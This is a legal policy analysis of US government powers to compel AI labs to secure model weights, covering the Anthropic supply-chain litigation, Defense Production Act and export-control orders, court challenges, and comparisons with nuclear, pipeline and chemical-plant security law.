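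On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

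The two decisions can coexist because they interpret different laws. The section 4713 ruling is more useful to the government. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position.

### Could the government exclude a lab for weak security?

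Poor protection of weights is closer to the purpose of these laws than a dispute over permitted uses is. If a lab's network is easy to enter, a foreign intelligence service could plant a hidden flaw in a model before the military receives it. That would be sabotage by an adversary, so it fits sections 3252 and 4713 even if the lab itself is loyal.

Theft alone is harder to fit into either law. Section 4713 mentions the risk that someone may "extract data", which describes copying weights well, but the extraction must be a way to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the information on it. A stolen copy leaves the military's model running normally. The government could argue that a thief can study the copy to find prompts that make the military's version misbehave. Section 3252 does not mention extracting data, so the government would depend even more on that argument.

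Officials would also need to show that they could not reasonably use a milder measure. A lab could propose an outside audit or new contract terms, such as those Congress provided for in section 1513, and ask why these would not be enough. In Anthropic's case, Lin noted that nothing in the record addressed which alternatives the department had considered. Better-prepared officials would present test results or evidence of a past break-in, and would explain why the lab was a greater risk than its competitors.

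If the department made weight security an essential term of a contract and the lab refused it, the Katsas opinion would help the department defeat a retaliation claim. But excluding the lab would not make the weights more secure. It would also end the contract through which the department could demand better protection, so threatening exclusion is more useful to officials than carrying it out.

### Consent, compulsion and the president's options

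A president who agreed with Feldman and colleagues that Washington is responsible for the labs' security could immediately offer everything in NSPM-11, because those measures depend on the labs' consent. But if a lab refused the five demands, the government would have to compel it to meet most of them.

| Measure | If the lab consents | If the lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Agencies and the lab exchange warnings | Agencies can still warn the lab |
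| Attack exercises | Government testers probe the lab's defences | Testers need legal authority to enter its systems |
| Staff vetting | Agencies help screen volunteers | Mostly limited to people seeking classified access or an export licence |
| Data-centre security | Advice, joint research and possibly money | Needs a contract, a licence condition or a new law |
| Secrecy of research | The lab delays or withholds a paper | A prior restraint, unless a narrow secrecy law applies |

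### The critical-infrastructure label

The president could also declare leading AI labs critical infrastructure. A 2001 law defines this as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on the country. Presidential policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, banking and information technology, and assigns a federal agency to work with each one.

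Designation as critical infrastructure mostly brings help. The Department of Homeland Security gave election systems this designation in January 2017, after Russian interference in the presidential election. State officials got priority for security assistance, but they kept control of their elections and could decline the help. A designated lab might get similar priority, along with legal protection for some of the security information it shared.

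Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not by itself require a lab to move its weights or vet anyone. Electricity companies and pipelines must follow federal security rules because separate laws authorise those rules, and no such law covers AI labs. The designation might create one duty, under a 2022 law that directs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to require reports of major incidents within 72 hours. But a large lab could be covered anyway as an information technology company, so the designation might add little.

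The five demands are meant to keep models from being copied. Supporters of the label can argue that so many hospitals, banks and agencies now depend on AI that losing a leading model would cause serious harm, but that is a reason to keep models running, not to prevent theft. Theft fits the 2001 definition as poorly as it fits the Defense Production Act's. Order 14409 treats hospitals, banks and utilities as the infrastructure that AI should help defend, and does not put the labs in that category.

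### How agreements compare with orders

An agreement can take longer than an order. The Defense Department and Anthropic traded emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026 without reaching a deal, whereas the June export order took effect within hours. Agreements save more time on complicated work such as moving model weights, because the government needs the lab's engineers to cooperate and a lawsuit could delay the work.

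Orders are easier to enforce than informal promises. A company that defies a valid order faces penalties, but a lab that breaks a promise usually risks only losing goodwill or contracts. RAND identifies competitive pressure as a weakness of voluntary security commitments. If the lab made its promise publicly, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a breach as deceiving customers, but customers cannot rely on a promise made inside a secret framework.

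Publishing a description of a lab's defences would help a thief, but officials can keep those details secret and still publish the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a screen that developers can use to check whether their models face review.

Agreements also leave less for courts and Congress to examine. Lin could judge Anthropic's designation because the law required written findings and the government had to produce its records. A lab that agrees to a request by phone creates no such record and has little reason to sue. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers have attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" and that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

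### The hypothetical lab makes a deal

Suppose the hypothetical lab earns $8 billion a year, including $200 million from the Defense Department and $150 million from contractors that use its model in military work. Officials offer it a partnership under NSPM-11 and present the five demands. They mention that its defence contract is up for renewal and that Commerce is watching its foreign sales.

The lab's lawyer estimates the cost of refusing. A supply-chain exclusion would put $350 million a year at risk, or about 4 per cent of revenue. An export order that stopped all sales for 18 days would cost about $395 million. The lab can survive either, but it cannot predict how long an export order would last, so it negotiates.

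| Demand | What the lab accepts | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Report on security | A confidential report every three months | Unannounced inspections |
| House the weights in a hardened site | Moving the master file within nine months | The 90-day deadline, and moving the copies that serve customers |
| Vet staff | Cutting access from 400 people to 150, and asking those 150 to volunteer for screening | Screening the whole company |
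| Bar foreign nationals | Individual limits on access, based on risk | A ban by citizenship |
| Keep research secret | Two weeks' notice before publishing key methods | A government veto |

The lab refuses the citizenship ban partly to avoid discrimination claims. Of the 150 people who keep access, 45 are foreign nationals, and 15 of those are permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum. The lab offers to reconsider if the department puts the restriction in a contract.

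The agreement gives the government more than it could get from any single law in the earlier sections, unless the weights were found to contain Restricted Data. But it depends on the lab remaining willing to comply. If the lab misses the nine-month deadline because a rival has released a better model, officials can end its contract or begin the process of excluding it, but neither step can compel it to move the file.

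## How a lab would challenge an order in court

A lab that makes a deal with officials gives up most of its chance to challenge their powers in court. If it refuses and they issue a formal order, it can sue. Suppose the Commerce Department uses the Defense Production Act to order the hypothetical lab, headquartered in San Francisco, to meet all five demands. The order gives the lab 90 days to move its weights and two weeks to take foreign nationals off the work. It also immediately bans the lab from publishing training methods.

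### The first two weeks

The lab must first decide whether to obey. If it refuses and is prosecuted, it can argue that the order was invalid, but its executives would risk up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if officials had used export law instead. Defying a judge's order is even riskier. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders for marching despite a court order, without deciding whether the order was constitutional.

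The lab therefore does what Charlie Bullock expected of Anthropic, complying under protest while it asks a court to suspend the order. Its response to each demand can depend on how easily it could undo the damage. It can restore engineers' access to the weights within days, and it can still publish a delayed paper. Moving the main training work would take months to reverse, so the lab plans the move but does not start it.

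A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, as Rozenshtein notes. The order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once, while both sides prepare to argue over a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. To get an injunction, the lab must show that it will probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

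The last two requirements are hard to meet in a security case. The test comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the need for realistic exercises outweighed the possible harm to whales. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning when it refused to suspend one of Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designations. According to the news site MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. A lab would have a stronger case if it could show harm that money cannot repair, such as the exposure of a trade secret or a ban on speech.

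The lab can usually choose between courts. Federal law lets a company sue federal officials where it has its headquarters, where the main events took place, or where the officials work, so this lab could file in San Francisco or Washington. The main exception among these powers is 41 U.S.C. 4713, the supply-chain law, which sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that the 60-day limit for filing such a challenge runs from the notice, so a company may have to start with incomplete information. According to Anthropic's brief, the company filed its petition on the basis of a notice it received on 4 March and did not receive the written determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

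### Which orders escape ordinary review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that sets out how agencies must make rules and lets people sue over agency decisions. A judge can cancel a decision that exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasonable explanation. The APA does not cover the president, so a lab would sue the officials who carry out a presidential order, as the steel companies sued Sawyer.

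Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The exemption, in the Export Control Reform Act, covers "functions exercised" under that Act, with two narrow exceptions. Two appeals courts have considered what judicial review remains.

In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged rules that moved files for 3D-printed guns from the State Department's control to Commerce's. The judges ruled 2–1 that Congress had made Commerce's export functions "in effect, judicially unreviewable". The ruling applies in California, where the hypothetical lab is based. The states had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, so some other kinds of claims may still be possible.

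The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) left open a narrow way to challenge an order. Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that the 2018 act did not allow this. The court agreed to consider whether Commerce had acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers), but required the company to show that Commerce had violated a "clear and mandatory" statutory limit. The company lost, and the court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

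The reasoning in that opinion is worse for a lab than the result. The judges doubted that a company could use this route to enforce an agency's own regulations, but the best argument against the June 2026 order was that remote access to a model is not a "release" under Commerce's regulations. The judges also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have settled the dispute, so a lab could gain little by citing the Remote Access Security Act.

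| Order | Ordinary APA review? | Where the lab would sue |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Yes | District court |
| Export control or is-informed letter | No | District court, for constitutional claims and flagrant excesses of power |
| Restricted Data decision | Yes, with procedures to protect secrets | District court |
| Patent secrecy order | Probably, after an appeal to the commerce secretary | District court |
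| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Yes | District court |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | No, but the law provides a similar review | D.C. Circuit only |

Even where Congress has barred APA review, a lab can usually bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a CIA employee dismissed after telling the agency he was gay could not sue under the APA, but it allowed his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. The 2018 act does not mention constitutional claims, so a lab could still argue that an export order violated its freedom of speech or its right to fair procedure.

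The APA has its own exceptions for military and foreign affairs. However, Donohue (2026), in a Stanford Law Review essay, finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exception and that the APA covers a growing number of national security measures. Officials who expect a lawsuit therefore have a reason to prefer export law to the Defense Production Act, even if export law suits the demand less well.

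### Secret evidence and deference

The government may say that its reasons for the order are classified. In export cases, a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation, *Judicial review of agency action*, allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge but not to the company or its lawyers. The lab would then have to answer accusations it could not read. If a secret report named an engineer as a foreign agent, for example, the lab might have records showing that the engineer was elsewhere at the time of the alleged conduct but not know to submit them.

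The lab has a right to see the unclassified evidence. *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company give up wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit could not review the president's judgment about the danger, but it ruled that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Judges can also decide a case without relying on classified evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and said it had used only the public record.

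The government can also withhold evidence from the court altogether by claiming the state secrets privilege, which can end a lawsuit. The Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft in 1991, and its contractors sued, arguing that the government had held back technology they needed. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this argument could not be tried without exposing secrets, and left both sides where they were before the lawsuit. A similar outcome would favour the government if the lab had already obeyed the order.

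Judges also defer to officials on security, and rarely second-guess their predictions about what an adversary will do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority in the court's September ruling against Anthropic, which found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk. But in ordinary cases, judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on that question in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). A lab should therefore put less effort into denying that China wants its weights and more into arguing that Congress did not give Commerce the power to move them.

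### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

The lab's broadest argument is that Congress never clearly granted such a major power, as the major questions doctrine requires. The leading recent case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026. President Trump had used IEEPA, the emergency powers law, to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The law allows a president to "regulate" importation during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Six justices ruled that it does not authorise them.

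Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, noted that no president had used the law this way in nearly 50 years, and that Congress had set clear limits whenever it delegated tariff powers. He also rejected exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way.

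Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs or national security, where Congress deliberately gives presidents broad powers. The government would cite this argument against the lab, because the order is meant to stop foreign spies. But Kavanaugh supported his view by noting that tariffs do not apply to goods produced in America. The lab could reply that its weights are made in America and that the order would apply even if it had no foreign customers.

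Roberts also left the government a possible argument. He wrote that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, and he did not decide how the major questions doctrine applies to powers the president partly shares. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine may "speak with less force" in such cases. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, turns this into a test of whether the president would still have any constitutional power to rely on if the statute did not support the order.

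The steel seizure case suggests that courts would defer less to the government over an order about a company's own property at home, so the Defense Production Act is more exposed to challenge than export law. Rozenshtein observes that Congress clearly meant the act to authorise some compulsion, but that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The lab could compare the act's words "upon such conditions" with the workplace safety law in a 2022 case, where the Supreme Court held that a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" did not allow a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

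Export controls are less clear. Del Terzo argues that presidents have no inherent power to stop a private company from selling civilian products abroad, but that the commander in chief may have some authority over technology with military uses. Model weights have both civilian and military uses. Congress also wrote the 2018 act specifically for export controls, whereas Trump was stretching a general emergency law.

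The government's best answer may be that an order to one lab is too small to raise a major question. The hypothetical lab earns $8 billion a year, while the student loan programme that the Court struck down in 2023 would have cancelled $430 billion of debt. The lab would reply that Roberts looked at the whole power a president claimed, and that a power to dictate one company's security would cover the entire industry. But according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, a majority of justices require more than significance before they apply the major questions doctrine. The lab should therefore also stress that no president has used allocation to make a company guard its own files.

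Because of the limits on review, a lab could also have a persuasive major questions argument against an export order and no effective way to use it. Under the major questions doctrine, a judge resolves unclear wording against the government. But the government wins under the D.C. Circuit's *ultra vires* test when the wording is unclear, because no "clear and mandatory" limit exists.

### Are model weights speech?

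Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel did not decide whether object code, the version a machine runs, also counts as speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

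Mark and Scher use this distinction to conclude that the First Amendment probably does not cover weights. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with colleagues, so the algorithms probably count as speech. Weights, like object code, instruct a machine, and people don't communicate by discussing trillions of numbers one by one. A critic could answer that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its weights are harder to separate from expression than an ordinary program is. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated object code as speech too, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

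The government could win even if a court decides that weights are speech. An order to secure the weights doesn't stop the lab from expressing any opinion or explaining any idea, and a lab that sells access to its model has never tried to publish them. A judge would probably ask only whether the order served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing theft by a foreign state would easily count as an important interest. A lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download would have a stronger claim, because the order would stop something it regularly does.

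A ban on publishing research is much harder to defend. In June 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government six to three, 15 days after a judge first stopped publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government lost even though the documents were its own secrets, whereas a training method belongs to the lab.

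The government would point to the *Progressive* case, in which a judge blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb, and to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban training terrorist groups, even in how to settle disputes peacefully. Mark and Scher note that the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But *Holder* involved a specific law passed by Congress, which banned help to particular groups, not publication to the world.

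Officials could try to replace the ban with a review before publication. Mark and Scher explain that courts can accept such a system if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government must justify each refusal. The order to the hypothetical lab has none of these safeguards, so the publication ban is the part a judge would be most likely to suspend in the first two weeks.

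*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is less useful to the lab. The Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, though several justices doubted that this covers all selection by algorithm. A lab could compare training a model to editing a publication. That argument would matter if officials ordered the lab to retrain the model to change its answers, but none of the five demands concerns the content of those answers.

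### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Whether the government must pay a lab that it orders to move its model weights depends on how much control the government takes.

If the order only regulates how the lab stores its model file, the lab will probably bear the cost. In 1942, the government closed most American gold mines so that miners would move to work that mattered more for the war. The Supreme Court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In similar cases, courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A lab that kept selling its model from a more secure building would struggle to show a taking.

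The lab's takings claim is stronger if federal guards control the site and decide who can access the weights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by requiring farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A lab could argue that losing the power to decide who enters is worse than having to admit visitors.

A lab would have the clearest claim to compensation if the government seized its property. In 1943, the government took over a coal company's mine to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court ordered the government to pay the company. The company received only $2,241.46, the loss it could trace to the government's control. The same principle would apply if officials took a lab's only copy of its weights, although the lab could claim far more.

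If officials copied the weights instead, the lab would still have them, but they might no longer be secret. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products or release it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government takes them if it breaks an explicit promise of confidentiality. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to seek a licence.

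This ruling is most useful to a lab facing the reporting demand. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of confidential information that companies provide, though the president can override the restriction for national defence. The lab should mark its security report as a trade secret and ask for a written promise of confidentiality. If officials later passed its training methods to a rival, as a government planning to merge the labs might do, the lab could claim compensation for the value it had lost.

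The lab would sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within six years. Suing there would not help a lab whose main complaint is that the order was illegal, because the court would treat the order as lawful when deciding the claim. The court also cannot hear a claim while the lab is suing over the same facts elsewhere, so the lab would have to finish its attempt to block the order first. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to stop the EPA from using the company's data because the company could seek payment later. A takings argument is therefore unlikely to stop the weights from being moved.

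### Fair hearings and retaliation

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The lab could argue that Commerce gave it neither. The government would answer that in an emergency it may act first and hold a hearing later, because advance warning might prompt a spy to copy the file immediately. That answer would be weaker if officials had spent months negotiating with the lab before sending the order.

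The engineers have rights of their own. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer at a private defence company lost his security clearance, and then his job, because of confidential reports about his associations. The Supreme Court ruled that officials needed explicit authorisation from Congress or the president to do this without letting him confront his accusers, and they had none. The lab's 400 engineers could make a similar argument against vetting, since the Defense Production Act does not provide for background checks on private staff.

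The government would cite two later cases. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court said that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should be reluctant to review a refusal. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), it allowed background checks on contractors' staff at a NASA laboratory. Both cases concerned people who worked with the government's own secrets or facilities, whereas these engineers work on a private company's model. The 120 foreign nationals could also argue that the order treats them all as suspects, but courts give the federal government wide freedom to treat people differently based on citizenship, especially when it cites security.

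A lab could also challenge reporting and inspection requirements under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the owners had no chance to ask a neutral judge or official to review the demand first. A written questionnaire is much easier for the government to defend than unannounced inspections because it gives the lab time to object.

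To win a retaliation claim, a lab would have to show that it had engaged in protected speech, such as criticising the administration, and that officials issued the order because of it. The outcome depends heavily on the record. In the two Anthropic rulings, one judge saw punishment for public criticism, while an appeals court saw a response to the refusal of a contract term. Officials could better defend a security order if they sent the same demands to every lab with comparable models and documented the threat. An order that applied only to the administration's loudest critic would be open to a retaliation claim, even if that lab's security was poor.

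### Can the government make engineers write code?

Moving the weights to a hardened site might require the lab's engineers to rewrite the software that trains and runs the model so that it works on an isolated network. The lab could argue that the government was forcing it to create something new, as Apple argued when the FBI wanted help unlocking iPhones.

The better-known case followed a December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, in which two people killed 14. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of one attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing its data. Apple estimated this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had not authorised the order and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case in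 March, so no higher court ruled on either argument.

In the New York drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein ruled that the All Writs Act of 1789, the law behind both requests, could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and not granted. A lab ordered to redesign its systems could make the same argument by citing section 1513, which relies on contracts.

The government's best answer is that Apple's engineers would have had to weaken a product the company had promised to keep secure, while the lab's engineers would be protecting theirs. Companies routinely write software to comply with safety and privacy laws, and judges do not usually treat that as forced speech. The Defense Production Act also expressly lets officials compel some work. The lab would do better to argue that the act doesn't cover this work than that its security code is a form of expression.

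### The order before a judge

The judge in San Francisco would probably not treat the five demands alike.

| Demand | Lab's best argument | Government's best answer | Likely early ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on security | Trade secrets and limits on searches | Congress authorised surveys, and the answers stay confidential | The lab must report |
| House the weights in a hardened site | Major questions, with a claim for compensation later | The site is a condition of an allocation the act allows | Uncertain, but the lab has the better argument |
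| Vet staff | No authority, and no fair procedure for the engineers | Access to a military asset justifies checks | Suspended until officials identify a power |
| Bar foreign nationals | The Defense Production Act does not cover it | Judges defer on foreign spying | Suspended, unless officials switch to export law |
| Keep research secret | Prior restraint | The harm would be grave and impossible to undo | Suspended within days |

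The government could respond by replacing the bar on foreign nationals with an is-informed letter covering access to the weights. The lab would lose ordinary review of that demand, and the judge would have far less reason to intervene, because giving a foreign engineer access to the weights is probably an export. Officials could not protect the publication ban in the same way, because export law's exemption from ordinary review does not block constitutional claims.

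### Why a company might settle anyway

Even a lab with a strong case may not want to wait for a ruling. Anthropic won its California case almost six months after the designation, and the government could still appeal. A rival could release several new models in that time. If the judge refuses an injunction, the lab may have to finish moving its weights before a court decides whether the order was lawful.

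Even if the lab won, it might not recover its losses. The APA allows courts to cancel an order but not to award damages. If an unlawful export order cost the lab $395 million in sales, the lab would probably recover none of that money.

A lawsuit could also expose the weaknesses the lab wants to hide. To prove that its security was adequate, the lab would have to describe its defences and admit past break-ins. A judge could seal the documents, but the government's lawyers and experts would still see them. The lab would also need the officials it was suing to approve export licences and renew contracts. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker's observation that officials can get enough leverage from a potential power without ever using it.

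The government has reasons to settle too. A defeat could limit its power over every lab, and a settlement with one company sets no precedent. It can also lift an order before the judge rules, as it did while Legion's lawsuit was pending, and keep the option of issuing another. Ralls, the wind-farm company, won its appeal in 2014 and settled with the government the next year. The hypothetical lab might likewise drop its case if officials removed the publication ban and gave it nine months to move the file.

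## What a law written for the purpose would contain, and whether Congress would pass it

Congress could settle most of the legal uncertainty with a statute specifying how labs must protect their weights. It has passed such laws for other industries. Federal law requires the owners of nuclear plants and major pipelines to guard them against attack, even if they do no business with the government, and until 2023 it required the same for chemical plants. Several AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, but their sponsors have talked mostly about testing models and stopping dangerous ones, and much less about theft.

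### Nuclear plants and the defined attacker

Running a commercial reactor requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and security is a condition of the licence. The commission's security rules, 10 CFR Part 73, start from a description of the attacker, called the design basis threat. A power plant must be able to defeat a well-trained team with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly helped by an employee, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the size of the team and other details secret. A separate version describes attackers trying to steal material for a bomb.

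Each nuclear power plant must have at least ten armed responders. The operator must vet everyone who can enter protected areas without an escort, using FBI fingerprint checks, employment and credit histories and a psychological assessment. A person who fails can ask for a review. At sites with enough nuclear material for a bomb, 10 CFR Part 11 also requires a federal background investigation of employees with access to it. The government investigates these private employees because of what they handle, even if they never see classified information. An AI law could require the same investigation of engineers with access to model weights.

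At least once every three years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests each nuclear power plant with a mock attack, in which a trained team carrying laser-equipped weapons tries to reach vital equipment. It also stations inspectors permanently at the plants. Owners pay for their own guards, and Congress requires the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees. The NRC can fine an owner, suspend or revoke the licence, or issue a security order that takes effect immediately. The owner can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

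A law that made labs reach RAND's SL5 without government help would require more of them than nuclear law requires of a reactor's owner. In the 1960s, an opponent of the Turkey Point plant in Florida argued that its designers should plan for an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule, now 10 CFR 50.13, that does not require owners to protect a plant against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government, because defending against other countries was the military's job.

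### Pipelines and the emergency directive

On 7 May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, for five days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security, issued a binding directive within three weeks of the attack.

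The TSA could move so quickly because in 2001 Congress had given it authority over the security of all forms of transport. In an emergency, it can issue a directive without public comment, though the directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. The first directive made operators of critical pipelines report cyber incidents within 12 hours, a limit later extended to 24. It also made them appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, who normally had to be a US citizen eligible for a security clearance.

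A second directive in July 2021 prescribed detailed technical measures. Operators complained that some did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and a year later the TSA rewrote the directive. Each operator now has to achieve certain results, such as separating its office network from its control systems, and chooses how in a plan that the TSA must approve. An AI regulator that wrote rules in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, since labs change their hardware and software far more often than pipeline operators do.

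### Chemical plants and the law that expired

Congress created a security programme for chemical plants in 2006. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which sorted the riskiest sites into four tiers. About 3,200 sites had to write security plans that met 18 performance standards, with stricter expectations for riskier tiers. DHS could reject a weak plan, but not just because it lacked a particular measure, such as a fence or a guard. Sites also had to run background checks on people with access to sensitive areas, including a check against the government's terrorist watchlist.

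The programme started badly. In 2013, GAO estimated that DHS might need another seven to nine years to review the plans it had received. DHS later cleared the backlog, and the programme won the support of much of the industry, but its authority was temporary. In July 2023, the House voted 409–1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired on 28 July. DHS could no longer inspect the sites, enforce their plans or screen their workers.

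| | Nuclear power plants | Critical pipelines | Chemical plants, until 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every licensed operator | Operators the TSA notifies | Sites DHS judged high-risk |
| Standard | Defeat a defined attack | Achieve set results under an approved plan | 18 standards, scaled to risk |
| Who inspects | NRC, with mock attacks | TSA | DHS |
| Who pays | Owner, including most of the regulator's costs | Owner | Owner |
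| Who is vetted | People with unescorted access | Mainly the coordinator | People with access to sensitive areas |
| Appeal | NRC hearing, then an appeals court | Appeals court | DHS hearing, then court |
| Penalties | Fines or loss of the licence | Fines | Daily fines or closure |

### What an AI version would need to settle

Nuclear law applies wherever dangerous material is. An AI law would need to apply wherever model weights are stored, because a cloud company may hold copies of a model it did not train. If the law covered only developers, a thief could steal the weights from the cloud company instead.

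Congress could base the security standard on a defined attacker, as nuclear regulation does, and RAND's security levels already describe several. A regulator might require SL4 for a lab's master copy of its model weights and SL3 for the copies that serve customers, then raise both as models improve. Testers could check the defences by trying to steal a dummy file of the same size. The government could pay for defences needed only against foreign states, on the principle behind 10 CFR 50.13, which exempts nuclear plant operators from having to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States.

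A vetting clause would need to say who runs the checks, what disqualifies an engineer and how to appeal. That would answer the objection from *Greene v. McElroy* that officials lack explicit authority. Congress would not have to bar foreign nationals, since nuclear plants can employ them after checking their immigration status. It could also leave out research secrecy, because a statute to classify AI research would face much stronger constitutional objections than a rule about physical security and account access.

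### What the FRONTIER Act says about weights

The most detailed public text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those that spend more. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

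Every large developer would have to publish and follow a safety plan that explains how it uses cybersecurity to protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its plan. If someone stole the weights or accessed them without permission, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe this had happened. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

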